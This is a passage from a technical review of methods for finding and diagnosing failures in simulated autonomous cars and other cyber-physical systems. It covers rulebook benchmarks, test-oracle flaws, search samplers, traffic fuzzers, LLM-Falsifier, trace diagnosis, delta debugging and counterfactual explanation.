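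The researchers tested this at a simulated four-way intersection with five other vehicles, which started at random positions and either went straight or turned. Each of the five objectives required the car under test to stay at least five metres from a different vehicle. The table shows how many objectives the search violated.

| How the search treated the objectives | One simulation at a time | Simulations in parallel |
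|---|---|---|
| Ranked in a list or a graph | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Separate but unranked | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

They also combined the five objectives into one that counted a run as unsafe only if it violated all five. The search using this combined objective found no counterexamples. A run that violated four objectives still counted as safe, so the search had little information to guide it.

Most of the gain seems to come from keeping the objectives separate, since ranking them added only one more violation. But the search with the combined objective used VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, while the others used a new bandit sampler, so the sampler may explain some of the difference. The paper reports only one result for each setting, with no measure of how much repeated searches would vary.

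### The ScenicRules benchmark

*ScenicRules* applies rulebooks on a larger scale. Its 19 rules range from not hitting pedestrians to limiting sudden changes in acceleration. There are more than 10^35 ways to order 19 rules, so *ScenicRules* sorts them into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and ranks the groups. A user can then change the rank of a whole group, so that for an ambulance on duty, making progress can rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

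Some rules needed more than the standard robustness formula. One requires the car to stay on the drivable area, and the natural score is how many square metres of the car lie outside it. For a car covering nine square metres, that score stays at 9 once the whole car has left the road, however far it goes. ScenicRules adds the square of the distance from the road in metres, so the score is 10 at one metre and 409 at 20 metres.

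To compare whole runs, the benchmark gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and adds up the weights of the violated rules to get an error value. In a rulebook with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, a run that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules has an error value of 9. The size of each violation does not affect the error value, so a light scrape counts the same as a high-speed crash.

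The researchers checked their ranking against people's comparisons of pairs of driving trajectories in 92 situations. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of cases, about as often as two statistical models trained on the data, which reached 79.1% and 82.3%. Individual annotators typically agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Separate rankings for each situation raised agreement to about 86%, but they appear to have been chosen using the same judgements they were scored on.

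The tests consist of 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. The researchers ran two driving agents through 30 variations of each scenario. One agent follows a planned path using hand-written control rules, and the other is a neural network trained by trial and error. Error values in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Scenarios | Agent | Runs violating at least one rule | Average error value |
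|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Hand-written | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Trained | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | Hand-written | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Hand-written | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Trained | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Hand-written | 98.0% | 0.265 |
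| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 92.7% | 0.105 |

Drifting from the centre of the lane also counts as a violation, so the high percentages do not mean that the cars nearly always crashed. The error values are more informative. The trained agent did slightly worse in ordinary traffic and considerably better in the near-accidents, although 27 scenarios is a small sample.

The highest error value in any run was 0.999. In a strict ranking of 19 rules, breaking the top ten is enough to reach that value, so the weights do not support the paper's interpretation that values this high indicate that nearly all the rules were broken.

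### Requirements that are wrong

A search will exploit any flaw in the requirement. In seven driving scenarios from the 2021 VerifAI study, the centres of two vehicles had to stay at least five metres apart. The monitor would record a violation if two cars 1.8 metres wide passed each other in adjacent lanes with their centres 3.5 metres apart, even though the gap between them would be a comfortable 1.7 metres. It can also miss real crashes, because when a 4.5-metre car runs into the back of a 12-metre bus, their centres are more than eight metres apart.

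The study describes its counterexamples as roughly collisions or near-collisions, but some may have been harmless passes. ScenicRules avoids this ambiguity by measuring the distance between the vehicles' outlines.

Small changes to a rule's wording also matter. ScenicRules tried checking only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road. This changed the rulebook's preference for 69 pairs of trajectories and lowered its agreement with people from 81.0% to 79.0%.

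In another case, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the rulebook, swerving to keep a safe distance was better, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. The distance rule did not account for who was responsible.

A run can also satisfy a conditional requirement without testing it. If the engine never exceeds 3,000 rpm, the rule about speeds above 4,000 rpm gives a score of at least 1,000. This score makes the run look very safe even though the engine never reached the speeds the rule covers.

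### Tests that cannot fail

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a harder-to-spot fault in the test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct. If the oracle gets the expected result from the system under test, an error can change the expected and actual results equally, and the test passes.

Canedo found this in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern whose width is twice the turning radius. Changing an entry in a speed table from 230 to 200 knots made the pattern 24% narrower. The test allowed only a 6% deviation but still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning function at the same wrong speed.

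Canedo used mutation testing, in which software introduces small faults into a program to see which ones the tests catch. Across 366 faults, 12 sets of automated checks caught only 3 that the hand-written tests had missed. Basing one check on the published flight procedure instead of the simulator's own values caught 8 more of the 46 faults in the holding-pattern code. Making the opposite change to a sound check elsewhere lost 4 of 19 detections. These figures come from a single system, and the same person wrote and evaluated the checks.

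Some of the checks also left out the aircraft's position. An aircraft once flew a correctly shaped pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle, and it passed every check because they covered the order of the turns and straight sections but not where it flew them.

A common safeguard, vacuity checking, replaces part of a requirement to see whether the verdict can change. It does not catch a test that takes its expected value from the system, because replacing either side of the comparison changes the verdict.

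A requirement written in temporal logic can also depend on a value that the model under test calculates itself. Canedo points to a standard falsification benchmark for engine control whose requirement limits such a value, but did not measure whether this hides any faults.

Driving tests largely avoid the problem when the simulator supplies every vehicle's true position. The problem would return if a monitor took the distance to an obstacle from the car's own neural network. If the network missed the obstacle, the brake would not respond and the monitor would record a clear road.

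## Searching for conditions that cause failure

A driving simulation can take a minute or more, so an overnight search may run only a few hundred. The sampler selects the conditions for each one. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two passive samplers (random and Halton) and three active ones (cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation). The toolkit's 2021 extension added a multi-armed bandit sampler.

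### Random tests and Halton points

The simplest sampler draws every feature uniformly at random from its range. If a fraction p of the possible conditions causes a failure, the chance that n tests include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When one condition in a thousand causes a failure, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of finding a failure. They take almost 17 hours if each test takes a minute.

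Failures are sometimes common enough for random testing to work well. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to test a neural network that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. They varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length, and the controller failed in 38 of 1,000 tests. The paper describes these tests as random in one place and as guided by a score in another, so 3.8% may not be the failure rate under purely random testing.

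Random points tend to clump and leave gaps. A Halton sequence is deterministic and spreads points more evenly. Its i-th value for each feature is i written in a prime base p, with the digits reversed and placed after the radix point. Each feature uses a different prime. The table applies this to the automatic brake from the 2017 study, with base 2 for the car's speed (0 to 40 miles per hour) and base 3 for the distance to the obstacle (0 to 60 metres).

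| Test | Base 2, reversed | Speed | Base 3, reversed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 = 1/2 | 20 mph | 0.1 = 1/3 | 20 m |
| 2 | 0.01 = 1/4 | 10 mph | 0.2 = 2/3 | 40 m |
| 3 | 0.11 = 3/4 | 30 mph | 0.01 = 1/9 | 6.7 m |
| 4 | 0.001 = 1/8 | 5 mph | 0.11 = 4/9 | 26.7 m |
| 5 | 0.101 = 5/8 | 25 mph | 0.21 = 7/9 | 46.7 m |
| 6 | 0.011 = 3/8 | 15 mph | 0.02 = 2/9 | 13.3 m |

Discrepancy measures how unevenly a set of points fills a space. It is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the space, between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the total volume. Halton sequences keep discrepancy low at every length, so a tester can stop at any time and still have a fairly even spread. With a grid, the tester must choose the spacing at the start, and stopping partway leaves part of the space empty.

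The method works less well with many features, because later features need larger primes. The seventh and eighth features use bases 17 and 19, so their first 16 points, (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on, all lie on one diagonal line.

### Moving probability towards failures

The cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into equal buckets. It starts by giving every bucket the same probability, and after each failure it raises the probability of the buckets that the failing test came from. Suppose a feature has five buckets with a probability of 0.2 each, and every failure takes a tenth of each bucket's probability and adds the total to the bucket that the failing test came from. One failure raises that bucket to 0.28 and lowers the others to 0.18. After ten failures in the same bucket, the sampler chooses it 72% of the time.

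This sampler finds many failures quickly, but they tend to resemble the first few. It also adjusts each feature separately, so it can miss combinations. For example, a car might fail only when the obstacle is on the left in dim light or on the right in bright light. Left and right produce equally many failures, and so do dim and bright, so the sampler leaves the probabilities where they started and spends half the tests on safe combinations. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with SCENIC and VERIFAI* suggests, as future work, checking which features vary together.

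Simulated annealing moves through the space in small random steps. It accepts any step that lowers the robustness value and sometimes accepts one that raises it, though less often as the search goes on. Accepting these steps helps it leave a point where every small step raises the value. The VerifAI documentation correctly classifies the method as active because it depends on the scores of earlier tests, although the 2019 VerifAI paper lists it as passive.

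Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the score of any untested condition, with a measure of uncertainty. The sampler then picks a condition where a low score is plausible, either because the predicted score is low or because the uncertainty is high. This calculation takes some time, but it is worthwhile if it saves a few slow simulations.

### The multi-armed bandit sampler

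The bandit sampler takes its name from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds, who has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. Here the machines are the buckets of the cross-entropy sampler and the payout is a counterexample. For each bucket, the sampler calculates

Q = μ + √(2 ln t / T)

where μ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, T is the number of tests in the bucket and t is the number of tests overall. The first term favours buckets that have produced failures, and the second favours buckets with few tests.

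For example, a feature might have two buckets that have had 100 tests between them. The first bucket has had 80 tests and 20 failures, so Q = 0.25 + 0.34 = 0.59. The second has had 20 tests and no failures, so Q = 0 + 0.68 = 0.68. The sampler tries the second bucket next, even though it has found no failures there. If seven more tests there find no failures, the second bucket's Q drops just below that of the first, and the sampler switches back.

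The text of the 2021 paper describes picking the bucket that minimises Q, but its algorithm takes the maximum. The algorithm must be right, since minimising Q would favour well-tested buckets with few failures. The text also defines μ as a proportion, while the algorithm counts counterexamples. With a count, the first bucket in the example would score 20.34 and the second 0.68, so the sampler would hardly explore. The researchers presumably intended the proportion.

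When a rulebook ranks several requirements, the sampler records which ones each failing run violated. It keeps only the most serious combinations found so far and credits only the buckets that produced them. If a new run is more serious than an old one, the sampler deletes the old one's counts. It therefore stops directing tests toward easy, minor failures once it has found something worse.

### Seven driving scenarios compared

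The researchers compared the samplers on seven scenarios based on the US road safety agency's list of situations that commonly precede crashes. Two involve a left turn across oncoming traffic, three involve overtaking, and two involve a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each search ran for 30 minutes in the CARLA driving simulator, and each simulation covered up to about 30 seconds of driving.

Cross-entropy found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer and Halton the fewest. The paper reports that the bandit sampler balanced the number and diversity of failures better, but it supports the claim about diversity with a plot of the sampled points, not a measurement. Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for collecting varied examples and active ones for quickly producing many similar counterexamples.

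Running five simulators in parallel made a bigger difference than the choice of sampler. The speed-up given in the text is three to five times, and the results for individual scenarios range from 2.73 to 5.04. The speed-up is measured by counting finished simulations. Some end early when a stopping condition is met, so chance differences in their length can push the ratio above five, the expected maximum for five simulators.

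The paper does not describe a neural network in the car under test. Its results are about how samplers behave in traffic scenarios and may not apply to searches for perception errors, where failures can be isolated points with no sign of them in nearby test results.

### Fuzzers that mutate traffic

Another family of tools starts from complete traffic scenarios and repeatedly changes them. *SimADFuzz* (2024) describes the usual design as a genetic algorithm, in which the program selects some scenarios as parents, combines parts of them (crossover) and makes random changes (mutation). The program then uses scores from the simulator to choose which offspring to keep. The tools differ mainly in how they calculate that score.

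*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Each scenario lists manoeuvres for the other vehicles, such as changing lane or accelerating to a given speed. Crossover swaps a vehicle in one scenario with a vehicle in another, and mutation replaces a single manoeuvre.

AV-Fuzzer's score is the distance the car could travel without hitting anything minus the distance it would need to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. A car moving at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. With 60 metres free, its score is 10. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves 40 metres, the score drops to −10. AV-Fuzzer calculates the score four times a second and uses the lowest value in the run. Unlike distance alone, the score accounts for a 40-metre gap being more dangerous at high speed.

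When a scenario comes close to a crash, AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search and explores variants of that scenario with twice the usual mutation rate. When the scores stop improving, it restarts by generating 1,000 random scenarios, comparing their vehicles' planned paths with those in all earlier scenarios, and continuing with the scenarios that differ most. This comparison requires no simulation.

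Li and colleagues ran each method for ten hours on a motorway and ten in a city. AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to cause failures, found 5, and random testing found 1. The researchers sorted the 13 violations into five types by cause, and another 180 hours of AV-Fuzzer produced 46 more, all of the same types. They took this as a sign that the search was saturated, but it may only have exhausted the types of violation that two roads and a short list of manoeuvres can produce.

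Apollo uses deep learning to detect objects, but the first two types of violation had other causes. In one, Apollo detected a fast car coming up from behind but did not predict that it would cut in. In the other, it planned a long curve around two slow cars and kept to that plan even after they sped up.

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also varies the weather and adds slippery patches to the road. It adds one vehicle, pedestrian or patch to a scenario, tries several mutations and keeps the version that produces the worst driving. It then adds another object to that version, so the scenario gradually gets harder. Limits on speed and starting distance rule out unfair tests, such as a pedestrian who jumps in front of the car at the last moment.

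DriveFuzz judges a run by how the car was driven:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

Here d is the smallest distance to another road user and c is a constant chosen by the tester. Acceleration or braking counts as hard above 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. The use of hard maneuvers as a measure comes from car insurers, some of which set premiums by how often a driver brakes or turns sharply. It lets the search detect a problem before the car gets close to anything, for instance when the car starts to slide. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, and the program counts every simulated frame of it, so one long emergency stop can lower the score more than a near miss.

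Ordinary software fuzzers prioritize inputs that reach code that earlier inputs did not. Kim and colleagues argue that code coverage gives little guidance for testing driving software, which runs the same loops continuously whatever the traffic does, so coverage soon stops rising even when the fuzzer has tried very few situations.

DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Of the new bugs, 17 were in Autoware, 13 in CARLA's built-in driving program and 3 in the simulator itself. The built-in program consists of path planning and conventional feedback control, so its 13 bugs have little to do with machine learning.

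A score shows that one scenario is more dangerous than another, but not what to change next. *VioHawk* (2024) uses traffic law to choose the changes. At each moment, the program marks the areas of the map that the car may not legally enter, such as an intersection while the light is red. It then changes the scenario to try to draw the car into one of those areas.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) splits the search into two stages. A genetic algorithm first looks for conflicts, meaning encounters between vehicles that could lead to a collision, and picks the most critical scenario. The second stage works only on that scenario. Half the time it targets the conflict with the shortest conflict time, and otherwise it picks one at random so that the search isn't limited to a single pair of vehicles. It then changes the other vehicle's driving according to the type of conflict.

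Once a fuzzer has found a failure, developers may want to check after every software update that it has not returned. Replaying the same scene is a weak check, because a small change in the software's timing could avoid the crash by luck. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose variations with different weather or vehicle positions that keep the original cause, such as two vehicles whose routes cross. Fixed rules then turn the proposals into scenarios in DriveFuzz's format.

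Industry cannot always use these tools. The fuzzer AutoFuzz mutates scenarios only in ways the simulator's grammar allows, and uses a neural network to predict which mutations will expose new violations. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners found it promising, but that many of their own scenarios are recordings they cannot freely modify.

### Compositional falsification

All these fuzzers run the complete system for every test. In their study of the automatic brake, Dreossi and colleagues divided the search so that they could examine the neural network separately. The procedure has three steps:

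1. Simulate the brake with an imaginary network that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sets of speeds and distances that are safe with each, keep S⁺ \ S⁻, everything in S⁺ that is not in S⁻. The study calls this the region of uncertainty.
2. Run the real network, without the rest of the system, on pictures that match those conditions, and look for wrong labels.
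3. Simulate the complete system under the conditions where the real network was wrong, and check whether it crashes.

Step 1 needs no pictures, because the imaginary networks get their answers from the simulator.

One condition in the region was a speed of 25 miles per hour at a distance of 40 metres. The distance determines how far away the obstacle appears in the picture, so only its sideways position and the brightness remained to be chosen. In step 2, AlexNet had tended to miss a car in the middle of the road in a dim picture. With such a picture, the complete simulation ended in a crash with a robustness value of −24.60. A test at 31 miles per hour and 56 metres also ended in a crash, with a value of −24.38.

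Step 3 is necessary because some candidates were harmless. The car stopped in time in a test at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, which gave a value of 9.93, and in another at 24 miles per hour and 35 metres, which gave 7.40.

For step 2, the researchers labelled 1,000 sample pictures with each network and interpolated between the results to map where that network was likely to be wrong. On 300 other pictures, the map's predictions differed from the network's labels 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. Such a map takes little computation and helps in choosing which full simulations to run, but it can miss isolated errors.

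The region of uncertainty can be too small because the two imaginary networks are either always right or always wrong. A real network may recognise an obstacle in one frame, miss it in the next and then recognise it again. In some systems, this inconsistency could cause a crash that neither imaginary network would cause, and step 1 would have excluded those conditions. Testers can avoid part of the problem by leaving out the always-wrong network and searching all the conditions that were safe with the always-right one, though this takes more work.

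In the study's second example, a simulated car used a real network, rather than an imaginary one, trained to recognise cows. The network was 95% accurate on the validation pictures. The researchers varied the cow's position and rotation and the redness of the picture, and found a cluster of conditions in which the network missed the cow. Most simulations using the misclassified pictures ended in a collision.

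In both examples, a learned component causes the failures, which makes the examples more relevant here than the fuzzing results. They do not show how much time the method saves, because the study does not compare it with a search of the complete system.

### A language model as the search algorithm

The samplers above receive only numbers. An engineer asked to make a car's speed exceed 120 would know to press the throttle and not the brake, without seeing any earlier results. LLM-Falsifier (Arjomandbigdeli et al., September 2026) tries to use this kind of knowledge by asking a language model to choose each test.

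The prompt contains the requirement as a formula, the names of the relevant outputs, and the name (such as "Throttle level at t=0.0s") and range of every input. For each of the ten most recent tests, it also gives the inputs, the robustness value, the outputs at several times and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value. The model generates one new set of inputs, the simulator runs it, and the loop continues until the robustness value is negative. The model also generates the first set of inputs, from a prompt that contains no earlier tests.

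Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, on 21 requirements from an annual competition for falsification tools. They ran it ten times on each requirement, with at most 100 simulations per run, while the competition entries were allowed 1,500. They ranked the tools by how many of the ten runs succeeded, and broke ties by the average number of simulations in the successful runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, sharing first place on two of them. On six, it succeeded with the first simulation in every run.

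The paper calls this nearly impossible for purely numerical methods. However, in its results FReaK, the strongest competitor, averaged 1.0 simulations on one of the six. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system and uses it to calculate promising inputs.

To find out which parts of the prompt help, the researchers started with a prompt containing only numbers and added information step by step, using a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. The table shows the number of successful runs out of ten and the average number of simulations in those runs.

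| Requirement | Numbers only | Plus names and formula | Plus outputs over time | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed at most 120 (AT1) | 9 runs, 25.2 | 10 runs, 1.4 | 10 runs, 1.4 | 10 runs, 1.2 |
| Speed limit that applies at low engine speed (AT6b) | 5 runs, 60.2 | 9 runs, 50.7 | 10 runs, 14.2 | 10 runs, 9.3 |
| Chasing cars (CC5) | 10 runs, 12.0 | 5 runs, 59.0 | 4 runs, 49.5 | 7 runs, 29.0 |
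| Neural network controller (NNx) | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 1.0 |

Giving the model names and formulas made the speed requirement almost trivial, while the outputs and critical time helped most on the more complicated requirement. On CC5, the model did best with numbers alone. More information can evidently make a small model perform worse when the names are no guide to what to do.

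Only four of the 21 requirements concern systems with a learned component. In all four, the neural network is the controller, and no images are involved. The main experiment's results for these four are below, again as successful runs and average simulations.

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network controller (NN) | 1 run, 97.0 | 10 runs, 2.0 | 10 runs, 38.6 |
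| Variant that is harder to violate (NNβ) | None | 10 runs, 30.9 | None |
| Another variant (NNx) | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 192.3 | None |
| Steam condenser (SC) | None | 10 runs, 45.1 | None |

The language model led on one of these and did worse than random testing on another. The smaller simulation budget may explain some of its failures, but FReaK's averages on the three it lost are all well below 100. The overall lead therefore comes almost entirely from systems without a learned component.

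The language model's training data might also have included the benchmarks. The competition's problems are public, and a model trained on papers about them could recall inputs that work. The paper's discussion of limitations does not mention this. Recall is not needed for the speed requirement. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, produced a short explanation that high throttle and low brake were needed, which follows from the names. Results improve when the prompt includes names, but this does not show whether the model is reasoning or recalling, because familiar names could help with either.

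The result on NNx is harder to explain. The smaller model succeeded at once even when the prompt contained neither names nor the formula, so it could not have reasoned about the physics and had few clues for recognising the benchmark. Language models may tend to try simple patterns first, such as a constant value or the ends of each range, and these patterns may happen to break the requirement. Uniform random sampling almost never produces them. Renaming the signals and altering the benchmarks would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

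Using a language model is slow and costs money. On the car benchmark, each step took an average of 82 seconds with gpt-5-mini and 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. A delay of 82 seconds is acceptable if a simulation takes several minutes, as AV-Fuzzer's did, but not if it finishes in a second.

### The orange car

In VerifAI's traffic-cone test, a learned component reads camera images. An active sampler, which received only a list of numbers and the robustness value for each run, searched for scenes that lowered that value. It found one in which the broken-down car was orange, like the cones, and the approaching car crashed into it.

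Colour has no effect on a car's brakes or steering, so a search over speeds and distances alone would have missed this failure. Testing the network on individual pictures could have revealed the perception error but not the crash. Dreossi and colleagues say that active samplers found such scenes efficiently, but they do not report how many simulations this took or how a random sampler performed on the same problem.

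How surprising the result is depends on the colours the search could choose from. An example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* has a similar scene, in which the broken-down car's colour is set by three numbers with ranges of 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.75 and 0 to 0.5. If these are the usual amounts of red, green and blue, they cover an eighth of all possible colours, mostly shades of orange and brown. With those ranges, the sampler would have produced an orange car very soon and could never have tested whether a white or blue one led to the same crash.

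## Finding the cause of a single failure

A failing run usually does not show which part of the system was at fault. To find out, an engineer can study the recording of the run, shorten the test, change its conditions, or replace part of the system and run the test again.

### Trace diagnosis

Engineers call the recording of a run a trace. Trace diagnosis marks the moment and the signal that decided the verdict.

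The table shows an invented trace of a car approaching an obstacle. The requirement is G[0,5](distance > 5 and speed < 14), with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. The neural network takes two seconds to recognise the obstacle. The car then brakes as hard as it can, slowing by 4 metres per second every second.

| Time | Network's label | Speed | Distance | Distance − 5 | 14 − speed | Smaller margin |
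|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | clear | 12 | 44 | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 s | clear | 12 | 32 | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 s | car | 12 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 s | car | 8 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 s | car | 4 | 4 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| 5 s | car | 0 | 2 | −3 | 14 | −3 |

The robustness value is −3, the lowest number in the last column. Trace diagnosis follows it back to the distance in the last row, so the engineer can ignore the speed limit when looking for the cause.

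Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues calculate this moment, the critical time, with rules that mirror those for the robustness value. In a nested requirement, the inner operator determines the critical time. Suppose an aircraft must come within a metre of the centreline in every ten-second stretch. The worst stretch starts at 20 seconds, and the aircraft gets closest during it at 27 seconds, when it is 3 metres away. The critical time is 27 seconds, because a slightly smaller offset at that moment would have improved the robustness value.

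The critical time can come long after the cause. The car in the table needs 18 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at least 23 metres from the obstacle. It passed that point at 1.75 seconds, after which the failure was unavoidable, but trace diagnosis marks 5 seconds as the critical time. Trace diagnosis also cannot mark the network's wrong labels, because the requirement covers only distance and speed.

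Real traces are much longer. In *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022) studied 361 satellite traces with an average of 438,224 records each. Their tool compares a trace with a catalogue of 34 typical causes of failure. For example, one requirement is that an angle must have at least one spike lower than 90° and shorter than half a second. In a failing trace, the angle had two spikes, one of 153.5° that lasted 1.8 seconds and one of 203.5° that lasted 4.2 seconds. Knowing that both spikes were too high and too long is more useful than having a list of the times at which parts of a formula were false.

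The tool finished within a minute for about 84% of the combinations of trace and requirement and produced a diagnosis in nearly all of those. Boufaied and colleagues did not measure whether engineers found faults faster with it. Another tool, presented in *Search-based Trace Diagnostic* (2024), produced informative diagnoses in a practical amount of time in 33 of 34 experiments.

### Comparing a failing run with passing ones

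To find a cause inside the system, engineers need to look at signals that the requirement does not mention. CPSDebug, presented by Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models*, does this for models built in Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems as diagrams of connected blocks. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the available tests, records the internal signals and uses the requirement to separate passing runs from failing ones.
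2. It infers properties that held throughout the passing runs, such as two signals always being equal.
3. It checks the failing run against these properties and notes when each signal first broke one.
4. It groups the violations by time and shows which blocks they came from.

One test used a model of an aircraft's elevators, the control surfaces that tilt its nose up or down. The model has spare sensors and actuators, so a single broken sensor does no visible harm. The researchers broke one position sensor on the left side at 2 seconds and another at 4 seconds, and the elevator stopped following the pilot's commands only after the second one broke. CPSDebug had inferred 96 properties from 149 passing runs, and the failing run violated 17 of them. The violations came from five blocks and fell into two groups, at about 2 and 4 seconds. CPSDebug's explanation therefore included the first broken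 sensor, even though the system still met its requirement after that fault.

CPSDebug found the exact origin of three of the four faults tested. It missed the origin of the fourth, a wrong condition for changing gear, because that fault affected only the timing of the change, and the inferred properties describe what is always true without covering how long things take. Three engineers from industry reviewed some of the output. One found it potentially very useful and the others somewhat useful, but two of the three could not clearly tell cause from effect.

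Neither test model has a learned component, and a perception error could be harder to find this way. In the invented trace, the network's label is "clear" when there is a car ahead. The label looks normal because it also appears in passing runs on empty roads, so the tool would need the obstacle's true position to detect that the label was wrong. Conversely, if none of the passing runs included rain, signals affected by rain would look suspicious even if they had nothing to do with the failure.

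### Delta debugging

A failing scenario may include a dozen vehicles and several minutes of driving, most of it irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed for ordinary software, removes parts of a test while checking that it still fails. It splits the test into parts, then runs each part alone and the test without that part. Whenever a smaller test still fails, it continues with that test. If none does, it splits the current test more finely.

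The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing test may still exist. Suppose a car crashes whenever vehicles A, B and C are present, and also whenever D and E are. The procedure could stop at A, B and C, although D and E alone would cause the crash.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) gives the example of a small rover that follows a track using a camera and a neural network. Its route has 20 recorded points, and it leaves the track at point 17. The procedure drops the last three points and then tries later starting points. The rover still leaves the track when it starts at point 9, 13 or 14, but not when it starts at point 15, so the shortened test runs from point 14 to point 17.

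Shortening a failing test to find the cause only works if the same test always gives the same result, which many simulators do not guarantee. Small differences in the rover's physics calculations, image processing and communication can change its path. Valle and colleagues also studied an elevator system from the manufacturer Orona, whose software makes random choices when it assigns elevators to passengers. If a shortened test passes once, the engineer cannot tell whether the removed part mattered or the test passed by chance.

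Valle and colleagues therefore run the original test many times, group the resulting failures by similarity and select the most common group. They then run each shortened test 30 times and apply two statistical checks:

- Fisher's exact test compares how often the original and shortened tests produce the selected failure. The shortened test must not be clearly less reliable.
- The Mann-Whitney U test compares measurements of the failures themselves. A p-value above 0.05 counts as evidence that they are the same failure.

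These rules are fairly lenient. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, a shortened test that failed in 12 would still meet the study's threshold for the first check. A p-value above 0.05 also means only that the data did not reveal a difference, which is more likely when there are few failures.

Thirty runs of a full-day elevator test take two to three hours, so the researchers developed a faster version of the procedure. It runs each shortened test once and continues if the failure lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average for the selected group. It uses the 30-run check only when a single run falls outside that range and to confirm the final test. If a shortened test fails the check, the procedure returns to an earlier test.

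The researchers compared the two versions on six elevator scenarios and three rover tracks, with ten attempts at each. The faster version had a lower median running time in all nine cases, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. It also shortened the tests significantly more in five cases. A third version started from moments when all the elevators were still. It shortened the tests significantly more in one elevator scenario, took about 43 minutes longer on average in another, and made no significant difference for the rover.

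In every case, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover tracks and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that this is because random differences have more time to build up in a long run. The method probably also explains some of the improvement, because a shortened rover test starts from a position and heading that the rover reached in a failing run, when it may already have been about to leave the track. Such a test is convenient for debugging, but it may leave out the earlier mistake that put the rover there.

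### Counterfactual explanation

A tester cannot remove the time of day or a car's colour from a scene, but can change them. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a failing test that makes it pass. An orange car crashed in VerifAI's traffic-cone test, and the obvious change to try is making the car white while keeping everything else the same. If the crash disappeared, the colour mattered, but the tester would still need a recording of the network's distance estimates to see whether the lane change had begun too early or too late. Fremont and colleagues checked the effect of shadows in a similar way in their study of the taxiing aircraft.

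*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that automates finding the cause of a failure in Simulink models. DeCaF collects passing and failing tests and trains a model to predict the result from the inputs. A search then uses the trained model to propose changes to each failing test, and the simulator checks whether the changed test passes. DeCaF turns the successful changes into an assertion, a rule about the inputs under which the system should pass.

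In one example, a car's engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first ten seconds. DeCaF's assertion limits the throttle to 54.5 for the first 7.14 seconds, requires a brake value of at least 212.3 between 16.67 and 33.33 seconds, and limits the throttle to 59.3 for a few seconds from 35.71 seconds. If the engine-speed requirement covers only the first ten seconds, as the description suggests, only the first condition can affect whether the car meets it, because the other two apply later.

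Ghazal and colleagues tested several versions of DeCaF on 402 failing tests of an automatic transmission, an adaptive cruise control and a line of cars following each other. The table shows averages for three of these versions.

| How DeCaF looks for a change | Failures fixed | Changes needed | Changes enough | Assertion holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing test, with an M5 model tree | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
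| Genetic algorithm, with a random forest | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
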